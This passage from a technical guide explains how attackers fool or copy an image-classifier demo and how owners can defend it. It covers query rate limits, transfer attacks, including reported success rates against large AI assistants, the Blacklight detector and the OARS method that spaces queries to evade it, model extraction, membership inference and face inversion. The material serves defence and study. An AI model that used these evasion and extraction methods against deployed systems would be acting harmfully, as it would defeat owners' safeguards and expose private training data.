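The last two make coarser changes, which compression preserves better. The test is strict, since a picture can lose more than 0.05 and still count as a dog. For ECLIPSE, 89% of the pictures lost less than 0.3. An attacker who knows that the marketplace uses JPEG can also compress every test picture before sending it, and keep only the changes that survive. An owner shouldn't rely on resizing or compression as a defence, but both probably stop many careless attempts.

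### What a rate limit does

An owner who can't make the network harder to fool can still limit how fast visitors query it. If an attack that uses the classifier's scores needs 50 queries a step for 200 steps, it makes 10,000 queries in all. At a limit of 60 queries a minute for each visitor, that takes about 2 hours 47 minutes. The delay would annoy a prankster, but it wouldn't stop someone with a reason to attack, who can leave a script running.

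An attacker can get around a per-visitor limit by posing as several visitors. With ten accounts, the attack takes 16 minutes 40 seconds, and with a hundred it takes 1 minute 40 seconds. The running example has no accounts, so its owner would have to count queries by internet address. Attackers can rent addresses in bulk, and everyone at a university may share a single address and therefore a single limit.

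| Attack | Queries | 1 account | 10 accounts | 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only, any wrong class (2026) | 39 | 39 seconds | 4 seconds | Under 1 second |
| Labels only, chosen class, loose limit (2026) | 645 | 11 minutes | 1 minute | 6 seconds |
| The example above | 10,000 | 2 h 47 min | 17 minutes | 100 seconds |
| Top class and its score, chosen class (2018) | 49,624 | 13 h 47 min | 1 h 23 min | 8 minutes |
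| Labels only, chosen class (2018) | 2.7 million | 31 days | 3 days | 7 h 30 min |

The shortest times assume that the attacker can send many queries at once. This works for gradient estimation because the 50 queries in a step don't depend on one another. On CIFAR-10, Krone and colleagues sent queries in batches of 64, which took more queries in total but only 13 rounds instead of 107. A walk along the boundary is harder to speed up because each query depends on the previous answer. The accounts can take turns sending queries, but the server's response time limits the speed.

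A limit of 60 queries a minute would have hindered the label-only attack of 2018, but it does nothing against an attack that needs only 39. A limit strict enough to stop that attack would also stop a visitor uploading a holiday album. A daily limit works better against the attacks in the middle rows of the table. At 500 queries a day, the 10,000-query attack would take 20 days from one account, or one day from 20 accounts.

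Lee and colleagues point out that an attacker can also defeat per-account checks by spreading queries over several accounts, and can mix in innocent pictures. The detection system Blacklight avoids the first problem by comparing queries across all visitors.

### Skipping the queries

An attacker who can get the model's weights doesn't need repeated queries. The running example's weights are public, so an attacker can run the white-box attack on their own computer and upload the finished picture. The demo receives only one query, so a rate limit doesn't stop the attack.

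If the owner has retrained the network, the attacker can use a similar one and hope that the picture fools both, which researchers call transfer. This works much better for untargeted attacks, where any wrong label will do. Two networks trained on similar photographs tend to misclassify the same altered pictures, but they don't necessarily give them the same wrong label. Ilyas and colleagues cite a 2017 attack on Clarifai in which another team made targeted examples using several networks at once, and only 18% of them transferred.

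Newer success rates are higher but hard to apply to a demo like this one. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) tested transfer between networks that read medical images. Between 75.5% and 79.0% of attacks succeeded on convolutional networks, the family that ResNet-50 belongs to, and more than 91% on vision transformers, a newer design. Allowing changes 16 times as large made almost no difference. Medical networks usually choose among a few diagnoses, so these figures are weak evidence of how often an attack would hit one class in 1,000.

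Transfer also works to some extent on the large AI models that people use as assistants. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) reports success rates of 82% on OpenAI's GPT-5 and 46% on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash for pictures altered by at most 8 brightness steps to suggest a different subject. With at most 4 steps, the attack almost never worked on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The method adapts to the target model's responses, so it still needs some queries.

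Attackers can combine the two approaches. Xu and colleagues use gradients from a similar network as hints about where to search, then check them with queries to the real one. Liu and colleagues warn that these hints are much less useful when the two networks differ in design or in the kind of pictures they handle. Lee and colleagues add that training a good stand-in for an ImageNet network is expensive. For most demos, the attacker wouldn't need to train one, because the owner probably started from a public network, which is the obvious stand-in. An attacker can also train a stand-in on the demo's answers, which is a form of model extraction.

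If the owner keeps retrained weights private, an attacker must either send queries or accept a lower success rate. Owners who publish the weights, as many do on Hugging Face, lose this protection and should assume that any visitor can make the classifier give any answer.

### Whether real attackers do this

In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues from universities and companies argued that people who attack machine-learning systems for gain mostly use simple tricks. In one case study, they examined phishing pages that had got past a commercial detector that checks how a page looks. The criminals had blurred or cropped company logos, and nothing suggested that they had used an optimisation algorithm. The researchers also said that companies put little effort into defending against adversarial examples because attackers mostly rely on simpler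 methods.

This probably still holds, because someone trying to get a picture of a banned product past a marketplace filter can make visible changes, and buyers don't mind a slightly odd photograph. They can crop the picture, mirror it, add a border or photograph the product from another angle, and after a few tries one version may get through. Researchers insist on tiny changes partly because a limit on distance from the original image makes attacks easy to compare, but attackers don't have to stay within that limit.

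The known attacks on AI platforms fit the same pattern. The intruders at Hugging Face and the people who exploited MLflow sought credentials, which are worth money regardless of a classifier's output.

Research from 2025 and 2026 shows what attacks have become possible, but not that anyone uses them outside research. Liu and colleagues attacked four commercial services. Panebianco and colleagues set out to measure how attacks would fare in the real world, and found that those using the fewest queries were also the easiest to detect afterwards. A simple program trained to recognise Square Attack's output was right about 99% of the time.

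Since 2022, however, the number of queries needed for an attack has fallen from 11,550, which took substantial effort, to 21, which cost less than a cup of coffee. Attacks also require less skill, because the attack code is free and an AI coding agent can adapt it to a particular website. Both changes weaken the argument that attackers don't bother because it is too much work, but not the argument that they have easier options.

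Successful attacks would also be hard to detect. Blurred logos are easy to spot once someone looks, but a good adversarial example looks like an ordinary photograph, and the filter that let it through would have recorded nothing unusual, so researchers might well not know if a few sellers were doing this. Such attacks are probably rare, but the evidence doesn't support a firmer conclusion.

In the running example, the people most likely to run thousands of queries are students trying out an attack they have read about. They will use some of the owner's GPU time and learn something, which is roughly the demo's purpose. An owner who relies on a classifier to protect something has more reason to worry, and needs to keep the queries for a while because this kind of attack can only be detected by comparing them.

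## Blacklight: detecting repeated queries

An attacker who builds an adversarial example through repeated queries has to send many nearly identical pictures, which ordinary visitors rarely do. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) tested eight attacks on an ImageNet network and found that consecutive attack pictures were 20 to 380 times closer together than two ordinary photographs picked at random.

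Each of these pictures looks harmless by itself, and researchers have had little success detecting single adversarial examples. Stateful detection instead compares each query with earlier ones. The server must store some information about past uploads, and its owner must decide how similar two pictures may be before the system flags them.

### One history per account

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) introduced the first detector of this kind. It keeps a separate history for each account. A small neural network turns every upload into a list of 256 numbers and is trained to give nearly the same list for a picture and for a rotated, shifted or brightened copy. The detector averages the distances from the new upload to the 50 closest earlier uploads from the same account. If the average is below a threshold, the service closes the account.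 Chen and colleagues set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary training pictures.

Chen and colleagues tested the detector on the small pictures of CIFAR-10, with random target classes and an attacker who saw only labels. The Boundary Attack needed 14,720 queries on average and triggered 288 detections. Ilyas and colleagues' label-only method needed 325,200 and triggered 6,377. Both averaged one detection every 51 queries, which is about the fastest rate possible because the detector needs 50 earlier pictures for its comparison. The attacker would have used up hundreds or thousands of accounts on one adversarial example. The best disguise they found, in which another neural network redrew each picture before the attacker sent it, still used up 97 accounts.

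These figures are reassuring only if accounts are hard to get. Chen and colleagues assumed that each account would require something like a credit card or a phone number. If accounts are free, the attacker opens a new one after every ban and carries on from the same point. In an example from Li and colleagues, the detector caught 6 of an attacker's 328 queries, and the other 322 were enough to finish the attack. An attacker can also find out how many queries an account allows before a ban and stop just short of that. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) reports that attackers needed between 2 and 21 accounts per picture, depending on the attack.

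The running example has no accounts, and a history kept for each internet address would be just as easy to evade. Newer attacks may not need a second address. The label-only attack by Liu and colleagues takes a median of 39 queries, so it would usually finish before the detector had 50 pictures to compare.

One remedy is to put everyone's uploads into a single history. Li and colleagues tried this with Chen and colleagues' detector and a million stored pictures. Checking each new upload took 12 seconds, while classifying it took 0.05 seconds. Li and colleagues designed Blacklight to make the same kind of comparison fast enough for a busy site.

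### How Blacklight compares pictures

Blacklight reduces each picture to a short fingerprint and looks for earlier fingerprints that overlap with it. For example, suppose a grey picture is a single row of eight pixels with brightness values 12, 60, 130, 135, 210, 220, 90 and 48, on a scale from 0 to 255.

Blacklight first divides each value by 50 and drops the remainder, which leaves 0 1 2 2 4 4 1 0. This removes most small changes to a pixel.

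Blacklight then slides a window along the row, one pixel at a time. A three-pixel window gives six overlapping pieces: 012, 122, 224, 244, 441 and 410. A hash function turns each piece into a number. Identical pieces always produce the same number, different pieces produce unrelated numbers, and there is no practical way to work back from a number to its piece. Suppose the six numbers are 417, 862, 95, 730, 288 and 951. Blacklight keeps only the largest few, here three, as the picture's fingerprint.

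The table compares this picture with a near-copy, in which an attacker has changed every pixel by two or three brightness steps, and with an unrelated picture.

| Picture | Pixel values | Coarsened | Numbers for the six pieces | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12, 60, 130, 135, 210, 220, 90, 48 | 0 1 2 2 4 4 1 0 | 417, 862, 95, 730, 288, 951 | 951, 862, 730 |
| Near-copy | 14, 58, 133, 132, 207, 223, 93, 51 | 0 1 2 2 4 4 1 1 | 417, 862, 95, 730, 288, 143 | 862, 730, 417 |
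| Unrelated | 200, 190, 170, 30, 20, 110, 120, 240 | 4 3 3 0 0 2 2 4 | 536, 604, 377, 819, 250, 95 | 819, 604, 536 |

In the near-copy, only the last pixel moved to a different coarse value, so only one piece changed. Two of the near-copy's three fingerprint numbers match the original's, which is more than half, so Blacklight flags the query. The unrelated picture shares the piece 224 with the original, but the number for that piece is too small to be in either fingerprint, so the two fingerprints have no numbers in common.

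An input picture in the running example consists of 150,528 numbers. With the window that Li and colleagues used for ImageNet, it yields about 150,000 hashes, of which Blacklight keeps 50. Blacklight flags a query that shares more than 25 of these hashes with any earlier query, regardless of who sent it. A lookup table maps each hash to the earlier pictures that had it, so the search takes about as long with a million stored pictures as with a thousand.

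Blacklight also uses two secrets. The first is a random shift applied to every pixel before coarsening. It stays the same from picture to picture, and it keeps an attacker from knowing whether changing a pixel from 48 to 51 will change its coarsened value. The second is a random value that goes into the hash function. Li and colleagues tested an attacker who probed Blacklight for its settings and then shaped each query to get around them. The attack worked on up to 25% of pictures without the secret shift, and on none with it.

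### What Blacklight achieved in 2022

Li and colleagues ran each of their eight attacks on 500 ImageNet pictures, with a limit of 100,000 queries. Against an unprotected network, the attacks succeeded on 20% to 100% of pictures. Blacklight detected every attack, usually within 8 queries, though the Boundary Attack took 42 on average. It also recognised at least 95% of the individual attack queries. When the server refused to answer the recognised queries, no attack succeeded, even if the attacker kept sending more.

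Blacklight rarely raised false alarms. It flagged 0.37% of a million ImageNet photographs and the same share of Flickr pictures that Li and colleagues collected by searching for one keyword at a time. It flagged 1.74% of YouTube video frames, which can be very alike. A standard copy-detection method flagged 67% of the same frames because it is designed to recognise even heavily edited copies.

Blacklight empties its store of fingerprints every day or two to keep it from growing indefinitely. An attacker could stop at each refusal and continue after the next reset, but with daily resets, the fastest attack that Li and colleagues tried this way would have taken 1,092 days.

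The Blacklight paper acknowledges that the system cannot detect adversarial examples that an attacker makes offline using a similar neural network, and that a future attack might not need near-identical queries.

### Spreading the queries out

Such an attack appeared about a year later. An attacker can learn from a refusal that two pictures were too much alike. OARS, a method by Feng and colleagues, uses refusals to find out how different two queries must be for the server to answer both, then spaces the rest of the attack's queries accordingly. It is added to existing attacks, and Feng and colleagues applied it to six. The table gives their results for four of these, using ImageNet pictures against a classifier protected by Blacklight.

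| Attack | Attacker sees | Goal | Success without OARS | Success with OARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues' gradient estimate | Scores | Chosen class | 0% | 100% |
| Square Attack | Scores | Any wrong class | 0% | 84% |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | Hard label | Chosen class | 0% | 50% |
| Boundary Attack | Hard label | Any wrong class | 0% | 38% |

To evade the detector on CIFAR-10, the gradient-estimating attack needed about 1,500 queries instead of 900, which adds less than a dollar at commercial rates. The largest extra cost was about $18, for a label-only attack aimed at a chosen ImageNet class.

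An owner could respond by counting less similar queries as matches. When Feng and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, the share of legitimate images flagged rose from 0.2% to 0.9%. Every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time, because OARS made its queries less similar to avoid the stricter test.

Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, showed that this problem is not peculiar to Blacklight. Suppose a detector flags any two pictures whose distance is below some threshold. To catch attack queries that lie further apart, the owner has to raise the threshold, and then more pairs of innocent photographs fall below it too. They proved an upper limit on the share of attack queries that such a detector can catch:

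detection rate ≤ P( ‖δ‖ ≤ K · M / (1 − f) )

Here ‖δ‖ is the distance between an attack query and the original picture, M is the average distance between innocent pictures, and f is the false-alarm rate. K is at least 1 and is larger for detectors whose similarity measure matches the real distances less closely. The limit falls if the attacker makes the queries differ more from the original picture or the owner allows fewer false alarms.

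The formula is too loose to be very useful in practice. It gives almost no information until attack queries are about as far apart as two unrelated photographs, and attacks such as OARS succeed with queries much closer together. Hooda and colleagues provide more informative measurements from tests of Blacklight and a similar detector on large image collections. At any given false-alarm rate, both detectors caught fewer attack queries as the queries moved farther apart.

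Spreading queries out also makes them less useful to the attacker, because the answer for a distant picture gives little information about which small change to make next. Li and colleagues had relied on this. They gave some attackers all of Blacklight's settings except the secrets. These attackers got their queries answered but never produced an adversarial example, because the queries were too different to be useful. OARS shows that there is a range of distances large enough to avoid a match in Blacklight but small enough for the attacker to learn from. A better detector would have to catch queries in that range without flagging too many ordinary visitors.

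By January 2026, Liu and colleagues had reported that Blacklight detected none of their label-only attacks. These attacks used few queries, but that can't fully explain the result, because Blacklight still detected at least 89% of older attacks when Li and colleagues limited them to 50 queries.

### Looking for a trend in the scores

In June 2026, Lee and colleagues proposed a detector with a looser similarity test and a second check to remove the resulting false alarms.

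The similarity test resembles Blacklight's but uses coarser pixel values and additional secret randomness. It randomly chooses which values to round up and which pieces to compare. Lee and colleagues found that an attacker could exploit Blacklight's shortcuts with queries that are alike by any sensible measure but have different fingerprints. The added randomness makes such queries harder to construct. The detector groups similar queries, regardless of which visitors sent them, and passes a group on once it contains at least 15.

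The second check takes the class that the network gave to the first picture in the group and tracks that class's score through the later pictures. For stills from a fixed camera, the score might go 0.91, 0.88, 0.92, 0.89, with no pattern. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the score tends to drift, perhaps 0.91, 0.87, 0.82, 0.76. The Ljung–Box test, a standard statistical test, estimates how likely such a pattern would be by chance, and the detector flags the group if that probability is low enough. The server computes the scores anyway, so this check also works on a site that shows visitors only the hard label.

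Lee and colleagues tried the detector on the same network as the running example's, ResNet-50. They mixed 5,000 ordinary photographs and 2,000 camera stills with the first 50 queries from each of 20 attacks. They did this for five kinds of attack: the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJumpAttack and a variant designed to evade Blacklight, Square Attack, and Guo and colleagues' method. These are the averages for ImageNet:

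| Detector | Attack queries caught | Innocent queries flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, recommended settings | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, retuned by Lee and colleagues | 54% | 0% |
| Two-phase detector | 100% | 6% |

Blacklight's 42% false-alarm rate is far above any in its original tests, mainly because of the camera stills. The rate depends heavily on what visitors upload, so a site for holiday photographs would have a different one. The two-phase detector's rate ranged from 3% to 9% depending on the attack, and was zero on CIFAR-10.

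The detector takes about 45 queries on average to react on ImageNet. That is soon enough for an attack that needs thousands of queries, but Liu and colleagues' attack would often have finished by then. Lee and colleagues did not test that attack.

They did test OARS, but only against the similarity test and on 20 ImageNet pictures for each of two attacks. Neither attack succeeded on any picture within 50,000 queries, while the same attacks beat Blacklight on 35% and 55% of the pictures. With only 20 pictures, an attack that works one time in ten would still fail on all of them about 12% of the time. Nobody has yet reported on an attacker who also tries to hide the trend in the scores.

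Innocent visitors can also send similar pictures with steadily rising scores, for example by gradually brightening a dark photograph of a fish and uploading each version to see when the network recognises it.

### Ten attackers among 10,000 visitors

When attackers are rare, a detector with a 6% false-alarm rate can flag far more innocent visitors than attackers. Suppose 10,000 people visit a demo and 10 of them are attackers. If the detector catches all 10 and wrongly flags 6% of the other 9,990, it flags about 600 innocent visitors, so only about one in 61 flagged visitors is an attacker.

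This calculation treats the 6% as a share of visitors, whereas Lee and colleagues counted queries. (Their definition could also mean a share of the flagged queries, but then the two rates in the table would have to add up to 100%.) If every innocent visitor sent ten pictures and each picture had a separate 6% chance of a false alarm, the detector would flag 46% of these visitors, or about 4,600 people. The real number would probably be much lower, because false alarms come mostly from pictures with similar backgrounds, so they tend to affect the same people repeatedly.

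A separate test comes closer to measuring how often the detector flags innocent visitors. Lee and colleagues gave it 300 innocent series of 50 ImageNet-sized pictures each, including camera stills and noisy copies of one picture, and it flagged none. With only 300 series, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, the detector would flag 100 innocent visitors along with the 10 attackers. Half of the flagged visitors would be attackers if the rate were 0.1%, but confirming a rate that low would take thousands of series.

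### Running a detector on a small demo

Stateful detection would do little for the running example, because an attacker can use its public weights instead of sending repeated queries. It is more useful to an owner who keeps retrained weights private.

Detecting repeated queries would add little computing load for such an owner. A Blacklight fingerprint takes up 1.6 kilobytes, so the fingerprints for 10,000 uploads a day take up 16 megabytes. Lee and colleagues' detector took about 5 milliseconds per ImageNet query without a GPU.

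Chen and colleagues warned that storing users' pictures for longer than necessary creates a privacy risk, which is one reason their detector stores lists of numbers instead. Blacklight's fingerprints are also safer to store than photographs, but an intruder who obtained both the fingerprints and the secrets used to compute them could compute the fingerprint of a known photograph and check whether anyone had uploaded it.

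A stranger can learn the same thing from refusals, without a break-in. If they upload a photograph from someone's private album and the site refuses it as a near-copy, they learn that somebody has sent it recently. Emptying the store every day limits this check to images sent since the last emptying. The first version of *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) suggested changing the secret in the hash function at the same time, which would stop anyone from matching old fingerprints with new ones.

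Visitors to a demo like the running example may also send near-copies innocently. If someone downloads the altered goldfish and uploads it again to see whether the network really calls it a shark, Blacklight would probably flag the second upload. It would probably also flag students who all upload the same picture from their worksheet. Li and colleagues removed exact copies from the Flickr and video pictures before testing, so their figures don't include them. On Flickr, they removed about 1,000 of every 80,000 pictures, and counting those as false alarms would have raised the rate from 0.37% to about 1.7%. However, the server can easily handle exact copies by repeating its earlier answer, which gives an attacker no new information.

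The owner then has to decide what to do with a flagged query. Banning the visitor is the harshest choice and the worst, because it would ban hundreds of innocent people. Li and colleagues preferred to refuse only the flagged query, which barely inconveniences an innocent visitor. But OARS depends on refusals, so refusing queries also helps the attacker measure the detector.

A false answer hides the detection better, but it also gives innocent visitors wrong labels. They can't distinguish these from the network's ordinary mistakes, which affect about one photograph in five. Li and colleagues decided against false answers partly because making them convincing takes more computing and record-keeping.

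Some defences instead change every answer slightly, so they don't need to identify attackers. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen et al., 2022, a different team from the one behind the 2019 detector) adjusts the scores to mislead attacks that rely on them, without reducing the network's accuracy. After 2,500 queries of Square Attack per picture, its CIFAR-10 network still classified 80.59% of pictures correctly, compared with 67.44% for the best earlier defence. This method does not protect against attacks that use only the hard label. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) adds random noise to every query. Qin et al. found that the protection depends on the size of this noise relative to the attacker's changes, so here too an attacker gains by taking bigger steps.

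Slowing down flagged queries seems the best choice for a small demo. A visitor who re-uploads the altered goldfish barely notices a ten-second delay, but an attack with 10,000 flagged queries takes almost 28 hours. If the server answers similar pictures one at a time, no matter who sends them, extra accounts don't shorten the wait. An attacker can still detect the delay and use it much like a refusal. An attack of 39 queries would also take at most six and a half minutes.

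## BigML and Amazon: copying a model through its answers

A detector like Blacklight looks for matching images, so it would miss a visitor who sends thousands of different photographs. The model's answers may still be enough to build a working copy of it, and they can reveal something about its training pictures. Researchers demonstrated this copying in 2016 on the commercial services Amazon Machine Learning and BigML, in some cases for a few cents.

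### Four exact copies

BigML and Amazon both trained a model on a customer's data and then answered queries about new cases. Amazon kept the model on its own servers and charged $0.0001 per prediction. BigML let customers download their models, but they could also keep a model hidden and charge other people for its answers. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) trained target models in their own accounts, then copied them through the public query interface.

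| Service | Type of model | What it predicted | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | The digit in a tiny picture | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | A person's income bracket | 1,485 | 2.5 minutes |
| BigML | Decision tree | Whether a borrower is a good risk | 1,150 | 10.5 minutes |
| BigML | Decision tree | Answers in a survey about steak | 4,013 | 35 minutes |

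Each copy gave the same answer as the original on every input the researchers tested. Copying the digit model cost 7 cents.

A decision tree applies a series of tests to a case until it reaches an end point, which gives a label and a confidence value. BigML reported that value to five decimal places, so it was almost unique to each end point. The researchers changed one detail of a case at a time and watched for a new value, which showed them what the tree had tested.

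BigML replied in a blog post, *Hype or Reality?* (atakancetinsoy, 2016), that no customer was charging for a hidden model's predictions, that complex models were harder to copy, and that it could easily detect and slow down a systematic search. The post also called the basic idea obvious, since any model that answers queries can label data for somebody else. This fairly describes how people now copy image classifiers, though the exact copies in the table relied on something more precise.

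### Solving for the weights

A two-class logistic regression multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and turns the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

The attacker chose the input x and can read the probability p, so they can undo the last step:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = w·x + b

Each answer therefore gives one linear equation whose only unknowns are the weights and the constant. A model with d inputs has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries are enough if none of the equations follows from the others.

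The two-pixel classifier from the earlier examples has two weights and a constant, so it takes three queries.

| Picture sent | Shark score | log( p / (1 − p) ) | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5000 | 0 | The constant is 0 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.0474 | −3 | The first weight is −6 |
| (0, 0.5) | 0.9820 | 4 | The second weight is 8 |

A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, so copying a two-class model of this kind would take 3,073 queries, or about 31 cents at Amazon's price. The cost doesn't depend on how many pictures the owner used to train the model.

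An altered picture can reveal even more about a model than a score. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a result by Otto and colleagues on sites that return the smallest change needed to alter a linear classifier's decision. If the site measures the change as a straight-line distance, a single answer reveals all the weights. In the two-pixel example, the nearest picture labelled shark differs from the goldfish by (−0.036, 0.048), which has the same proportions as the weights −6 and 8. The running example instead limits how much each pixel can change, so its altered pictures mostly reveal the signs of the weights.

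### Why this fails on a deep network

ResNet-50 has 25.6 million weights spread over about 50 layers. Between layers, each unit passes on its total if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. The picture determines which units are on, and the attacker can't see which, so the equations are no longer linear and their form changes from one picture to the next. They also have no unique solution, because an owner could double the weights leading into a unit and halve those leading out without changing any answer, as Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues point out in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019).

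An attacker can copy a very small network by solving approximately for its weights and constants. Tramèr and colleagues copied one with 2,225 of these unknowns in 11,125 queries, and the copy matched the original on 99.96% of test cases.

Cryptographers have since developed a more exact method. They search for inputs at which a single unit is about to switch on or off, then compare the network's outputs on either side of that point to work out the unit's weights. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) recovered both the layout and the weights of small image networks. Recovering the weights of a network with two convolutional layers took about 1.5 million queries and less than three minutes.

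That attack used the network's raw outputs, but similar ones need only hard labels. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) reports success on a version of LeNet-5, an early network for reading digits. Depth is the main obstacle. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) found that some units almost never switch, and that observing such a switch becomes exponentially harder as layers are added. Upload pages make the attack harder still, because ordinary image files round away the tiny changes it relies on. None of these attacks is close to recovering a ResNet-50 behind such a page.

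### Training a copy on the answers

An attacker can copy a network's behaviour without obtaining its weights. They collect pictures, send each one to the demo once, and train their own network to give the same answers. The demo's answers replace manual labelling, which is often the expensive part of preparing training data.

Researchers can judge a copy by its accuracy, the share of test pictures it labels correctly, or by its fidelity, the share on which it gives the same label as the original, right or wrong. ResNet-50 labels about 81% of ImageNet pictures correctly, and an equally accurate copy that made all its mistakes on different pictures would agree with it on only about 62%.

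A competitor who wants a working product needs the copy to be accurate. Agreement with the original matters more to someone who wants to use the copy to prepare adversarial images for the original or to study its training data.

It is hard to train a copy that closely agrees with the original because training involves chance. In a test on small clothing images, Jagielski and colleagues gave a hypothetical attacker every advantage, including the original's training images and the same random starting weights. Agreement peaked at 93.7%, and was 73.6% on adversarial examples. A copy trained this way can therefore be a good classifier but give different outputs from the original.

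In all the recent results below, the attackers saw only the hard label. Raj and Varma (2025), in *Examining the Threat Landscape*, sent 5,000 random ImageNet photographs to networks that an owner had retrained for another task. Their copy was a large public vision transformer with a new last layer. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, used an AI image generator to make the pictures from prompts containing little more than the class names. Thesia and Suthar (2026), in *DiMEx*, also used a generator, but searched for pictures that the original model could not clearly assign to one class.

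| Source | Original network and task | Queries | Original's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raj and Varma | ResNet-50, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 5,000 | 97.6% | 94.7% | 93.8% |
| Raj and Varma | ResNet-50, 256 kinds of object | 5,000 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 60.2% |
| Raj and Varma | ResNet-50, 67 kinds of indoor scene | 5,000 | 81.6% | 47.2% | 48.3% |
| Shi and colleagues | ResNet-34, 100 classes | 150,000 | 79.9% | 60.5% | – |
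| Shi and colleagues | ResNet-34, 200 classes | 200,000 | 64.6% | 46.0% | – |
| Thesia and Suthar | ResNet-34, house-number digits | 2,000 | – | – | 52.1% |

At Clarifai's 2018 rate, 5,000 queries would cost $12 and 200,000 would cost $480. A free demo charges nothing.

Copying works well for classifiers with ten everyday classes and badly for one with 67 kinds of room. The attacker's pictures explain much of this difference. Jagielski and colleagues gave their attacker the original's training pictures without the labels. With 250 queries, the copy agreed with a house-number classifier 96.4% of the time, compared with the 52.1% that Thesia and Suthar reached with eight times as many, though Jagielski and colleagues' attacker also saw scores. Without real pictures, an attacker can't check how good the copy is and has to guess when to stop, according to *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*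 (2025).

Accurate models are easier to copy. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) compared 180 attack set-ups in *Attackers Can Do Better* and found that copies reproduce an original's correct answers much more reliably than its mistakes. Raj and Varma's results fit this pattern. When they retrained only the last layer of ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the original was 80.2% accurate and the copy agreed with it 71.6% of the time. When they retrained every layer, accuracy rose to 97.6% and agreement to 93.8%.

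Some of a copy's accuracy doesn't come from the original model. Shi and colleagues' network classified 80.6% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly before any queries, after training only on generated images. Querying the original 200,000 times raised this to 87.9%. Jagielski and colleagues found something similar on ImageNet, where they copied a classifier trained on a billion Instagram pictures. After 1.3 million queries, the copy's top five guesses included the right class 94.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the same network trained on ImageNet's own free labels.

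A demo that recognises goldfish and toasters therefore gives someone who copies it little they couldn't get elsewhere. The answers are worth more if the labels required rare expertise, such as a specialist's judgement of skin lesions, though suitable pictures are then probably harder to find too.

### Was this picture in the training set?

An attacker who doesn't want to copy a model may still try to find out whether a particular picture was in its training set. This is called membership inference. For a model trained on ImageNet, the answer is already public. But if a clinic trained a model on its patients' photographs, confirming that someone's photograph was in the training set reveals that they were a patient there.

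Networks tend to give the correct class a higher score on pictures they were trained on. The simplest attack guesses that a picture was in the training set whenever that score exceeds a threshold, such as 0.95. This wrongly flags easy pictures, which score highly whether or not the network was trained on them.

A better attack sets a separate threshold for each picture. The attacker trains their own networks, called shadow models, on similar data. Suppose the shadow models trained without a certain photograph give its class a score of about 0.80. If the demo gives it 0.98, the photograph was probably in the training set. If those shadow models also give it 0.98, the demo's score is very weak evidence of that. *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (2025) describes both kinds of attack.

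The best membership inference attacks used to require hundreds of shadow models. In *Imitative Membership Inference Attack*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) replaced these with a few models trained to imitate the target closely. Their attack was substantially more successful than earlier ones and used less than 5% of the computation.

Even if a site hides its scores, an attacker can test whether a photograph was in the training data by sending slightly altered versions and checking whether the label changes. The label tends to be more stable for pictures the network has trained on. This used to take many queries, but *Res-MIA* (2026) describes an attack called You Only Query Once, which needs far fewer because it crafts the altered picture carefully. *XposedMIA* (2026) lists attacks that use explanations of which parts of a picture mattered, so a heat map like Ostrichinator's could also help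 an attacker on a demo with private training data.

### Recovering a face

Model inversion tries to reconstruct what the training pictures for a given class looked like. Fredrikson and colleagues demonstrated it in 2015 on a face-recognition model with 40 classes, one for each person. They searched for the picture that the model scored highest for a chosen person, and got a recognisable face.

With black-box access, recovering one face took about 20,600 queries, or 24 minutes at 70 milliseconds each. All 40 would have taken about 800,000 queries and 16 hours. Tramèr and colleagues instead used 41,216 queries to copy the model, then ran the inversion on the copy, where they could compute gradients directly. The 40 faces looked the same as those from the original model. Solving for the copy took ten hours, but the attacker had to contact the server for less than one hour.

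This model was very simple, and its classes were people. Inverting the goldfish class of the running example would at best produce a picture of a typical goldfish. Inversion is therefore mainly a danger for models whose classes are individual people or whose typical pictures are sensitive. *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks* (2025) gives the example of a medical classifier that reveals what a rare condition looks like.

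*PPO-MI* (2025) explains that newer attacks on deep networks search among an image generator's outputs instead of all possible pixel combinations. This keeps the results realistic, but some details of a convincing face may come from the generator rather than the person.

Inversion attacks can also use labels alone. BREP-MI (2022) checks the labels of points all around a starting picture to find the direction that leads deeper into the target class. *From Head to Tail* (2025) reports that earlier label-only attacks need millions of queries. It proposes using about 2,500, but in the label-only setting it targets only the people whom the model exposes most.

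### Rounding, hiding and watermarking

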